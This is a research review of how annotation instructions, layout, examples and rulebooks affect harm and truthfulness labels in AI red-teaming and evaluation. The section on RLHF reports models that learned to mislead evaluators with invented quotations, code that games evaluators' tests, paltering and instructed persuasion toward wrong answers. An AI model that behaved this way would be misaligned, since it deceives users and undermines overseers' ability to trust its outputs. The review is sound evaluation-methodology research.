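Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming mainly as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts. They cared about how many attacks succeeded and about the attacks' coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detecting harmful or contradictory text, and checked their results against labels. People who think of red-teaming as a search have less reason to question the labels, although a search that counts harmless replies as successes will look more productive than it is. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with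 single prompts, so their datasets cannot show how a model behaves when a conversation gradually turns harmful.

Working conditions influence who keeps doing this work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teaming can harm red-teamers' mental health, partly because they have to act out hostile roles, and that insecure employment adds to the danger. It recommends more stable jobs and exercises that help people step out of the role after a session. If the red-teamers most affected by the material leave first, experienced teams will gradually contain fewer people who react strongly to it, and their harm labels may become more lenient.

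Researchers who reuse a dataset can also lose track of where it came from. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace BeaverTails to OpenAI jailbreak prompts and community red-teaming, but its creators say they drew on Anthropic's attacks and a Chinese safety dataset. A developer who relied on the first account might test a model on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's data and treat matching results as independent confirmation, even though many of the questions came from the same crowdworkers.

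## Experiments that change the instructions

Red-teaming campaigns differ in their attackers, target models and annotators as well as their labeling instructions, so comparing their labels cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. An experiment can isolate it by having similar groups of people label the same items under different instructions. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly on tweets and other short texts rather than chatbot replies.

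### Opinions, short definitions and detailed criteria

Röttger and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive instructions, tested it on 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK. They randomly divided the workers into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. Three earlier annotators had split two to one over each tweet.

One group gave their own opinion of whether each tweet was hateful. A second group used detailed written criteria to judge whether each tweet was hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, which covered abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members for belonging to it.

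| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Workers given the short definition agreed with each other no more than workers asked for their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about. The workers given the definition apparently filled the gaps in it with their own views. A developer who defines toxicity in a sentence or two and treats the resulting labels as objective is probably collecting opinions.

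The less common label made up about 20% of labels in the opinion and short-definition groups and 17% in the group with detailed criteria, so the rise in agreement can't be explained by nearly everyone starting to choose the same label. These shares can be calculated from the published figures by rearranging the formula for kappa to get the chance agreement in each group.

In the published prompts, the group with detailed criteria was also the only one asked to disregard personal feelings. That one sentence is unlikely to explain a rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but a fourth group given the request and the short definition would have shown whether it did. Röttger and colleagues also compared the workers only with one another, so although the workers evidently read the criteria the same way, they may not have read them as intended.

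### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Detailed rules often break a broad judgement into narrower ones, as OpenAI did with its question about harm. A developer might collect answers to the narrow questions and use software to determine from them whether the text breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the text breaks the rule.

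Balagopalan and colleagues invented four rules, one each for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on an online forum. A dog broke the pet rule if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Some Mechanical Turk workers answered a yes-or-no question about each of these features without seeing the rule, and software counted any "yes" as a violation. Other workers read the rule, judged whether the dog broke it and then gave their reasons. Each rule had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. The researchers call the questions about features "descriptive" in a different sense from Röttger and colleagues, because the workers reported features and not their opinion of the rule.

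People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. They also tested other explanations. The gap remained when they told workers the setting without the rule, for instance that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces. Changing the order of the questions made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

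Some of the gap may arise because errors add up when answers are combined. If workers wrongly answer "yes" to each of three questions 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they wrongly report a violation in about 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³). This can't be the whole explanation, because workers who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The problem grows with the number of questions. With BeaverTails's 14 categories of harm, labelers with a false-alarm rate of just 1% in each would mark about 13% of harmless answers unsafe.

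The forum comments are the closest of the four settings to toxicity labelling, but they provide the weakest evidence. Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately and found a significant difference between conditions (p ≤ 0.05) for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Chance alone could produce up to about 5%. Twenty labels per condition are too few to detect a small shift in any one comment, so the evidence of a small average shift across all 2,000 comments is stronger.

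The workers were also not assigned to conditions at random in the usual sense. Balagopalan and colleagues released the conditions in successive batches, and different kinds of people may have been online for each batch. They also stopped anyone who had worked on one condition from joining another for the same rule. The gap remained after they controlled for age and gender among the workers who reported them.

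The choice of question also affected classifiers. For forum comments, training a small language model on direct judgements instead of combined features improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. Accuracy was measured against people's direct judgements, which favours a model trained on them. That is the right target for a developer who wants software to decide as people would, but one looking for every possible harm might prefer the stricter labels.

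### Telling annotators about dialect

Instructions can also change labels by giving annotators information about the text, without changing the definition of offence. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators for several widely used datasets had rated tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets.

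In one experiment, crowdworkers judged whether tweets were offensive to them personally and whether they could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet, some were also told its dialect, and others were asked to think about the author's likely race. Workers who knew that a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to label it offensive.

The effect has at least two plausible explanations. Workers may have realised that a word they took for an insult was ordinary in that dialect, so the extra information corrected a mistake. They may also have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, which could lead them to excuse tweets that really were offensive. Explaining the unfamiliar words to one group without mentioning dialect or race would help to distinguish the two. Röttger and colleagues cite the experiment and say that such prompts reduce racial bias but do not definitively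 eliminate it.

### Screen layout

Labels can shift even when annotators receive identical definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through the platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of five screen layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples and labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In each layout, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

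| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

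The highest rate of hate speech was a quarter higher than the lowest. A developer who changed the layout between tests of two models could easily mistake the effect of the layout for a difference between the models.

Putting both categories on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common. People could select both categories, but some may have picked one and moved on. Others may have focused on how the categories differ instead of judging each separately. The hate speech button also came first, and Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they should have added a layout with the buttons reversed.

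Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each category, used a category less often when it came second, which could be due to fatigue. The order mattered much less when the two questions about a tweet followed each other directly. Kern and colleagues report that the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels between the two orders in this setup is significant, with a t-statistic of 5.93. Treating all the labels as independent gives a t-statistic of only about 2.1, and allowing for individual labelling habits would normally lower it, so the difference may be chance. The gap between 26.8% and 33.5% is nearly five times as large and much harder to dismiss as chance.

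Majority labels from different layouts often disagreed about individual tweets too. For hate speech, alpha between any two layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Two panels of three people using the same layout would also disagree, so layout does not explain all of the disagreement. Repeating one layout with new people would have provided a baseline.

A developer cannot apply a fixed correction for layout, because experiments have found opposite effects. Kern and colleagues summarise an experiment from the previous year in which annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both categories shared a screen, and 34% to 35% when they had separate screens. In the newer experiment, separate screens raised the share of tweets labelled offensive.

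### Examples in the instructions

Examples in instructions clarify a rule, but they can also narrow what people write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written test questions, mostly about short passages. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the collected questions followed it. In the instructions for questions about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", as did 88% of the questions workers wrote.

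These figures alone do not prove that workers copied the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students in language processing to write questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a task about identifying people and things in a passage, the most common pattern fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. The experiment is good evidence that examples make these patterns more common, but with only ten participants it can't reliably show by how much.

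This research is about what people write, so it applies more to red-teaming attacks than to labels. Anthropic gave its attackers a few example topics, while STAR deliberately steered its attackers with generated instructions. Attacks that resemble the examples could inflate a safety classifier's test results, as near-duplicate attacks can. Parmar and colleagues found this problem with their question-answering models, which scored about 3% to 7% lower on questions that did not follow the pattern of the examples. They recommend showing each worker a different random selection of examples. For labelling tasks, that would also stop one unusual example from influencing everybody, but annotators would then have slightly different instructions.

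### Rulebooks of 300 lines

Detailed criteria greatly improved agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that people can't keep longer sets of rules in mind and that language models should apply them instead. Both work for Cisco AI Defense, part of a security vendor that sells this kind of classification, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

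Each category of harm has its own rulebook, called a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour such as a threat or a sustained campaign. The constitution also contains worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Annotators label intent and content separately. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content.

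Four people used the full rulebooks to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. Berlin and Swanda then compared three of these people, the same three throughout, with three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label for intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
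|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

For harassment, the rates correspond to about 17 conversations for the people and 15 for the models, which is no real difference. For non-violent crime, they correspond to about 118 for the people and 33 for the models.

One dispute may account for most of those 118. Berlin and Swanda describe a request to download a copyrighted film for free, which one of the four annotators flagged and the others did not, and note about 100 similar cases. If the three annotators compared included the one who flagged it, and the similar cases split the same way, piracy accounts for roughly 100 of the 118. People would then have disagreed on only 18 of the other 292 conversations, or 62 per 1,000, which is lower than the models' overall rate. If that annotator was left out, piracy accounts for none of the disagreement,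 and people were very inconsistent about other crimes. Publishing the comparison for all four possible groups of three would show which is true.

Berlin and Swanda attribute the piracy labels to annotators' intuition, because the rulebook lists piracy as a crime. But one of its rulings on borderline cases classifies the question "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information. An annotator who passed the film request may have been following that ruling.

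### Two ways in which people departed from the rules

Berlin and Swanda also examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about intent. They found two recurring problems in the human judgments.

Some annotators chose one category when several applied. A request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs met all three requirements for harassment, but two of the four annotators did not flag it as harassment. Berlin and Swanda think those two probably filed it under hate speech alone. In other cases, annotators filed a crime under financial harm.

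Annotators also reacted to alarming language without checking the requirements. Two of the four labelled a request to write a bomb threat as harassment, although the request named no real target. Others flagged political criticism of public figures.

The habit of choosing one category may have more to do with the task than with the length of the rulebook. Each model received one rulebook at a time and answered only for that category, while the human annotators had to consider all the categories for each conversation. Kern and colleagues' annotators also used fewer labels when they saw two categories together. Before replacing people with models, a developer could ask people about one category at a time and see whether the problem disappears.

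Reacting to alarming language looks more like a failure to apply the rules, and Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably reduce it. But they object that the rules change often and retraining everyone after each revision would cost too much. That is a reasonable practical argument for using models, but not evidence that people cannot learn the rules.

The comparison cannot show whether the long rulebooks helped or hindered people, because only the models also used a short definition. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 cases per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 with the rulebook. Berlin and Swanda report this 57-fold reduction in their abstract. Harassment makes up less than 1% of such traffic, so the models may disagree more often about the conversations that could involve it.

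### Unanimity and correctness

Models, like people, can all agree because they make the same mistake. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that similar training may give models the same biases.

Changes to the harassment rulebook show how uncertain the correct answer was. The first version excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda compared its results on HarmBench with the human labels, they found that it had missed 26 of about 40 conversations labeled as harassment, including 23 that all four annotators had flagged. Many of the missed requests were for defamatory stories about named politicians. Later revisions reduced the share missed from 65% to 48%.

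Berlin and Swanda thus tested the rulebook against human labels, but relied on the rulebook when they described the annotators' failures. Both comparisons are useful for finding disagreements, but they don't establish who was right. To establish that, people who had seen neither set of labels would have to decide what the category should cover.

The rulebooks also did not remove ambiguity. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations, counting intent and content separately. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, the models had relied on different passages of the same rulebook. For example, one passage might treat a slur as harmful while another exempted educational discussion. Adding a ruling for every dispute makes such conflicts more likely unless someone checks each new ruling against all the old ones.

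### What fixed categories leave out

The case for tighter rules is strongest when a label has to represent a policy, because people can read a written rule and object to it but can't inspect the private standards of five crowdworkers. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) adds that most hate speech datasets should ideally use prescriptive instructions, since they exist to train classifiers, which need consistent labels. It also acknowledges that experts can disagree even when they apply criminal law.

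Critics object that consistent labels may hide legitimate disagreement. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read annotators' comments to find what fixed categories miss. They took 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler, a red-teaming dataset of prompts and the pictures image generators made from them. They asked 637 people of varied ethnicity, age and gender to rate the harm in about 50 images each and choose reasons such as violence, sexual content or bias. The annotators could also add comments in their own words.

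Many of the 5,372 comments did not fit the categories. Annotators described fear, sadness or disgust, and fear was common even for images they had not labelled harmful. Some treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others dismissed it as a technical fault. Nudity tended to draw attention away from stereotypes in the same picture. Annotators also judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

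These comments only partly support the objection. Fear of a distorted face may be a real effect that the categories omit, and a developer who wants to know how pictures affect people should record it. But judging the prompt instead of the image departs from the task, and counting it as a different view of harm would make the image labels less accurate. Researchers can use the comments to tell these cases apart, which they cannot do from a category label alone.

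The comments are not a representative sample of the annotators' objections, because a third of the annotators left none, while 90 people left more than 20 each and so wrote at least a third of the total. Wang and colleagues also write in their abstract that guidelines influence which images people flag, but their study cannot test this because all the annotators worked from the same guidelines.

Wang and colleagues had every annotator rate how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Men's average rating was 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's was 0.98 and 1.21. If annotators are asked only whether an image is harmful, they have to decide whose reaction counts, and they may decide differently. Wang and colleagues write that people agreed more about harm to themselves, but the agreement score they report is lower for harm to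 oneself (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66).

Wang and colleagues want comments and disagreements to supplement policy-based evaluation. A developer can tighten the rules and still record disagreement by asking annotators both whether an output breaks the written rule and whether they personally object to it. If many annotators object to outputs that the rule permits, the developer has a reason to reconsider the rule. Kern and colleagues' results suggest testing the order and layout of the two questions first, because answering one may affect the answer to the other.

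### Cause and generalisation

Röttger et al. and Kern et al. both randomly assigned annotators to groups, which then labelled the same tweets. The groups differed only by chance before they saw the instructions, so large differences in their labels almost certainly came from the instructions or the layout. It is harder to tell which part caused them. Detailed criteria contain definitions, exceptions and examples, and an experiment that introduces them together cannot show whether a developer could get the same improvement from ten good examples alone.

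The effects may be smaller on ordinary data. Both teams drew their tweets from the same collection of about 25,000 and deliberately chose many that earlier annotators had disagreed about. These made up all of Röttger and colleagues' sample and nearly two-thirds of Kern and colleagues'. Instructions are more likely to change a label when the text is borderline. In a test made up mostly of plainly harmless replies, the same change of wording would probably change fewer labels, although those few could still matter if harmful replies are rare.

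The annotators in these experiments were mostly crowdworkers in Britain and North America who did a short task and left. Contractors who spend months on a project can ask questions and receive corrections, so a confusing layout might affect them less. They may also have to follow rules that change during the project, as OpenAI's contractors did when the company reversed its priorities between training and evaluating InstructGPT. None of these experiments tested how such a change affects people who have already learned the old rules.

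Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which changes in question wording affected answers about opinions more than answers about facts, which suggests that instructions affect judgements of truth less than judgements of offence. But annotators often have to decide whether a true statement is misleading or whether a small error makes a whole answer false, and the wording of the instructions could easily affect both decisions.

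## Tests of how well people judge whether an answer is true

An annotator can recognize an insult by reading it, but a false statement can look exactly like a true one. To label it correctly, the annotator needs time, some knowledge of the subject and a source to check against. Suppose a chatbot says that a 2019 trial gave antibiotics to 800 people with colds and found no benefit. An annotator who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds may label the answer true, although the trial may not exist. Checking requires a search for the trial, and finding nothing would not prove that it doesn't exist.

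An advantage of truthfulness labels is that researchers can often establish the right answer independently and measure how often annotators are wrong, not just how often they disagree. These independent answers can also be wrong, since published factual benchmarks contain errors.

### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a response affects how well people notice its errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to write some responses as an authority on the topic and to sound cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers then checked each response for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers labelled a sample of about 300 responses themselves to estimate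 the true error rates. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Version | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the more assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found fewer. These rates imply that the crowdworkers caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% of those in assertive ones, even if every response they flagged contained an error.

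The researchers' own rates correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also knew which hypothesis they were testing. The crowdworkers' rates are more reliable because they come from several times as many responses. Even if the true error rate had been the same for both tones, crowdworkers would still have reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones.

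Crowdworkers missed most errors even in responses generated without an instruction about tone, and the way Hosking and colleagues combined labels may have contributed. In their first experiment, they collected four labels per response, used the most common one and counted a tie as half an error. The tone experiment had a similar design. If each annotator independently notices 30% of the errors, this rule records only about 22% of them.

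The annotators also had little time. They were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and their median pay was over £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took less than three minutes, including reading the request and checking both responses for all seven kinds of error.

In the first experiment, agreement was lowest for factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals. Hosking and colleagues describe this range as good agreement, but AC1 tends to be high when flags are rare. Annotators who each flagged about 16% of the responses at random would also have reached roughly 0.64, and their combined labels would have shown factual errors in about 7% of responses, close to the 6% found in the experiment. The effect of tone suggests that annotators were not flagging at random, but the AC1 does not show that they noticed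 the same errors.

Telling a model to sound cautious also tended to make its responses shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this problem by changing only words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture of a social situation with a model's explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

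Park and colleagues describe these figures as averages over the three types of error they planted, but the detection rates for those types average 58%. The figures make sense only if they also include the error-free explanations, in which case part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. An increase in missed errors probably accounts for some of it, because tone had the largest effect on explanations with a missing step. People found these omissions hard to notice in any tone, flagging 39% of them compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details.

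The explanations were about moral questions, so the experiment supports the tone effect but does not measure its size for factual answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a three-round evaluation of chatbot answers, similarly found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

### A bad impression spreads to the facts

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether annotators could judge facts separately from overall quality. They showed some annotators a pair of responses in which one belonged to a different request. For example, a request for a sloe gin recipe might get a correct explanation of how to mend a bicycle tyre. That response would be useless to the person asking, but it would still be accurate.

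Annotators gave the mismatched response a lower rating more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it as less relevant and did not mark it down for repetition. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that annotators quickly formed a bad impression of the response and then expected it to have other faults.

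Judgments of factuality alone would be weak evidence for this explanation. If the request gives the specifications of a kettle and the response describes a toaster, an annotator may call the details wrong because they are wrong for the kettle. The instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request, but some annotators may have overlooked this. Judgments of self-contradiction are better evidence, because describing the wrong product does not make a response contradict itself.

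The reverse problem arises when annotators give a single score for quality. A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less. In the experiment on tone, ratings of quality and assertiveness were correlated at 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. A preference model trained on such scores could still learn to reward a confident tone.

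### Long wrong answers and short right ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used answers with deliberate errors, so the researchers knew where the errors were. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the results by hand. Some versions were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The major errors were blatant. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

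A total of 377 American crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects. They turned each group's choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, which is the chance of winning with ties counted as half a win:

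expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Crowdworkers rated long correct answers 1091 and long answers with major errors 1025. That 66-point gap gives the correct answer an expected score of 59%, not far above the 50% that would mean no preference. The experts' ratings were 1162 and 892, which give the correct answer an expected score of 83%. Crowdworkers also rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, with an expected score of 58% for the wrong answer, while the experts preferred the short correct answers.

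The experts made only 200 comparisons, about 33 for each version, so their ratings are less certain. They agreed little with the crowdworkers on those comparisons (Cohen's kappa was 0.08). Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since many pairs differed only slightly and annotators could choose a tie.

An annotator who prefers a long wrong answer to a brief correct one may have noticed the error and still found the long answer more useful. Wu and Aji therefore asked annotators to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This greatly improved GPT-4's judgements of accuracy but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers', which suggests that many crowdworkers did not notice the errors or did not check for them, even when asked about accuracy separately.

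### Answers that learn to persuade

Developers train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so errors that annotators miss can affect what models learn. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two small models before and after this training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had been trained with RLHF.

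For the passages, the researchers trained the model in two ways, using either a preference model that had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about such passages or one that had learned from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, as a stand-in for human judgement. The training barely improved the accuracy of the answers, but people made more mistakes in judging them.

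| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general comparisons | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between the two options, which would be wrong 50% of the time. The scoring contributed to this, because it counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, which was an error whenever the answer was right. The scoring cannot explain why evaluators approved wrong answers more often, because they had to be at least 75% confident to approve.

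After training, the first model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations and argued more consistently. The second model wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the three to five tests that evaluators had thought of. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model than those from the original, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

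Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per question and used all of it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not test a group with more time, so their results don't show how many of these errors a longer limit would have prevented.

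### Flaws in the training setup

In late 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to reproduce the training with a newer model and found serious problems in the original setup. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. During training, the model was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, by GPT-4o's estimate. The preference models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

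The critics repeated the version of the experiment that used general comparisons, this time with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. When both this model and the preference model had the full passage, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the critics reintroduced the missing text problem with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the preference model's scores rose. The original result evidently depends on details of the setup.

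*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team defends withholding the passage from the preference model as a realistic imitation of people who have no time to read long sources. This is a fair argument about annotators under time pressure, but a weaker defence of cutting the text for the model that has to answer, since a developer would normally want that model to have the information it needs. The team argues that many companies with less computing power also shorten their texts.

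The dispute is about whether ordinary training makes models misleading. Whichever side is right, people who judged the arguments under a three-minute limit approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. The critics did not repeat this study, so their experiment cannot show whether people would catch more errors from the repaired model.

Newer models can also mislead people when instructed to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers told models to steer people towards wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points compared with a control group, and DeepSeek v3 lowered it by 17.5. These results do not show how often models mislead annotators in normal work.

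Truthfulness labels can also miss misleading answers, because an annotator who checks an answer sentence by sentence could correctly label every sentence true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined paltering, which means misleading someone with selective but technically true statements. In a test of a marketplace assistant, training on human feedback nearly doubled the harm that paltering did to users' decisions.

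### Screening, feedback and marking uncertainty

Selecting better annotators has not been enough to prevent these errors. Wen and colleagues gave 45 people a trial on the reading task and dropped 10, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. The remaining 35 approved more than 40% of wrong answers even before the model's training.

For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had annotators compare 560 claims from AI-written answers with nine or ten news articles per topic. Six candidates labelled 42 claims as a test, and the researchers hired the four who met their standard. They gave these four detailed feedback after the test and again after the first batch. Annotators had to quote evidence for most labels and could mark any label as uncertain without penalty.

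Alpha across the four annotators and one of the researchers was 0.49, lower than the figure for toxicity in TRuST. The study had no group without screening or feedback, so it can't show whether these measures helped. Agreement might have been much worse without them, because the articles were long and the annotators had to decide whether evidence "strongly implied" a claim. Annotators who read the same articles can reasonably disagree about that.

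The uncertainty marks were more informative. Alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims that nobody had marked uncertain and 0.38 on the rest. A developer could use such marks to decide which claims need another annotator or a specialist, which would cost less than collecting extra labels for every claim.

Uncertainty marks would not catch an error that everyone feels sure about. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained than before. The marks are more useful for finding ambiguous claims than persuasive falsehoods, so a developer should also have someone check a random sample of the confident labels.

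### Evidence and advice from a model

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested crowdworkers on a task closer to a developer's real work. The crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate, and could search the web. Their judgements matched reference labels from higher-quality human raters 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among five or six crowdworkers raised this to 80.6%, while an automated fact-checker reached 87.7%.

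If the annotators' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that many of them misjudged the same sentences.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help from a fact-checking model. They focused on 280 sentences that the model was unsure about. People without help were right about 69.3% of these sentences. Showing them the model's search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy to 73.3%, while none of the other eight kinds of help made a significant difference.

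The model's reasoning and verdicts had large effects on people's accuracy, but these cancelled out because they helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. When the model was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though they had seen an on-screen warning that the model could make mistakes. Evidence alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the model was right and did not detectably lower it when the model was wrong.

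The benefit of evidence is less certain than the danger of verdicts. The p-value for evidence was 0.023, and even if none of the nine kinds of help worked, at least one result that low would appear by chance about one time in five. In a later round, evidence no longer helped, and the full set of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate (p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, because unassisted annotators from the same pool were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. But the pool was also working more slowly, averaging 13 sentences an hour compared with about 25 in the first round. The later figure includes people with assistance, who had more to read, so the comparison isn't clean. Less careful annotators may also have left in the meantime. Practice, slower work and the loss of those annotators could each have raised accuracy.

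Model-written critiques involve a similar trade-off. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenAI's critique-writing model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In their own experiment, two opposing arguments about the same sentence neither caused over-reliance nor improved accuracy. Developers who want people to check a model's errors independently have good reason to show them sources first and hide the model's verdict until they have recorded their own.

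### Politics, knowledge and reasoning style

Everyone in the Google DeepMind study could search the web, so it did not measure the effect of searching. It also did not examine whether annotators' backgrounds affected their judgements. Research on crowdsourced fact-checking of news provides evidence on both.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, and 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated articles after seeing only the headline and opening lines. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another.

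This does not quite make the crowd as good as a fact-checker, because it is easier to correlate with the average of three people's ratings than with one person's. If fact-checkers' ratings correlate at 0.6 with one another, an equally good fourth fact-checker would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of the other three. A crowd that correlated with that average at only 0.6 would be slightly worse than the fourth fact-checker, though still impressive for people who had not read the articles.

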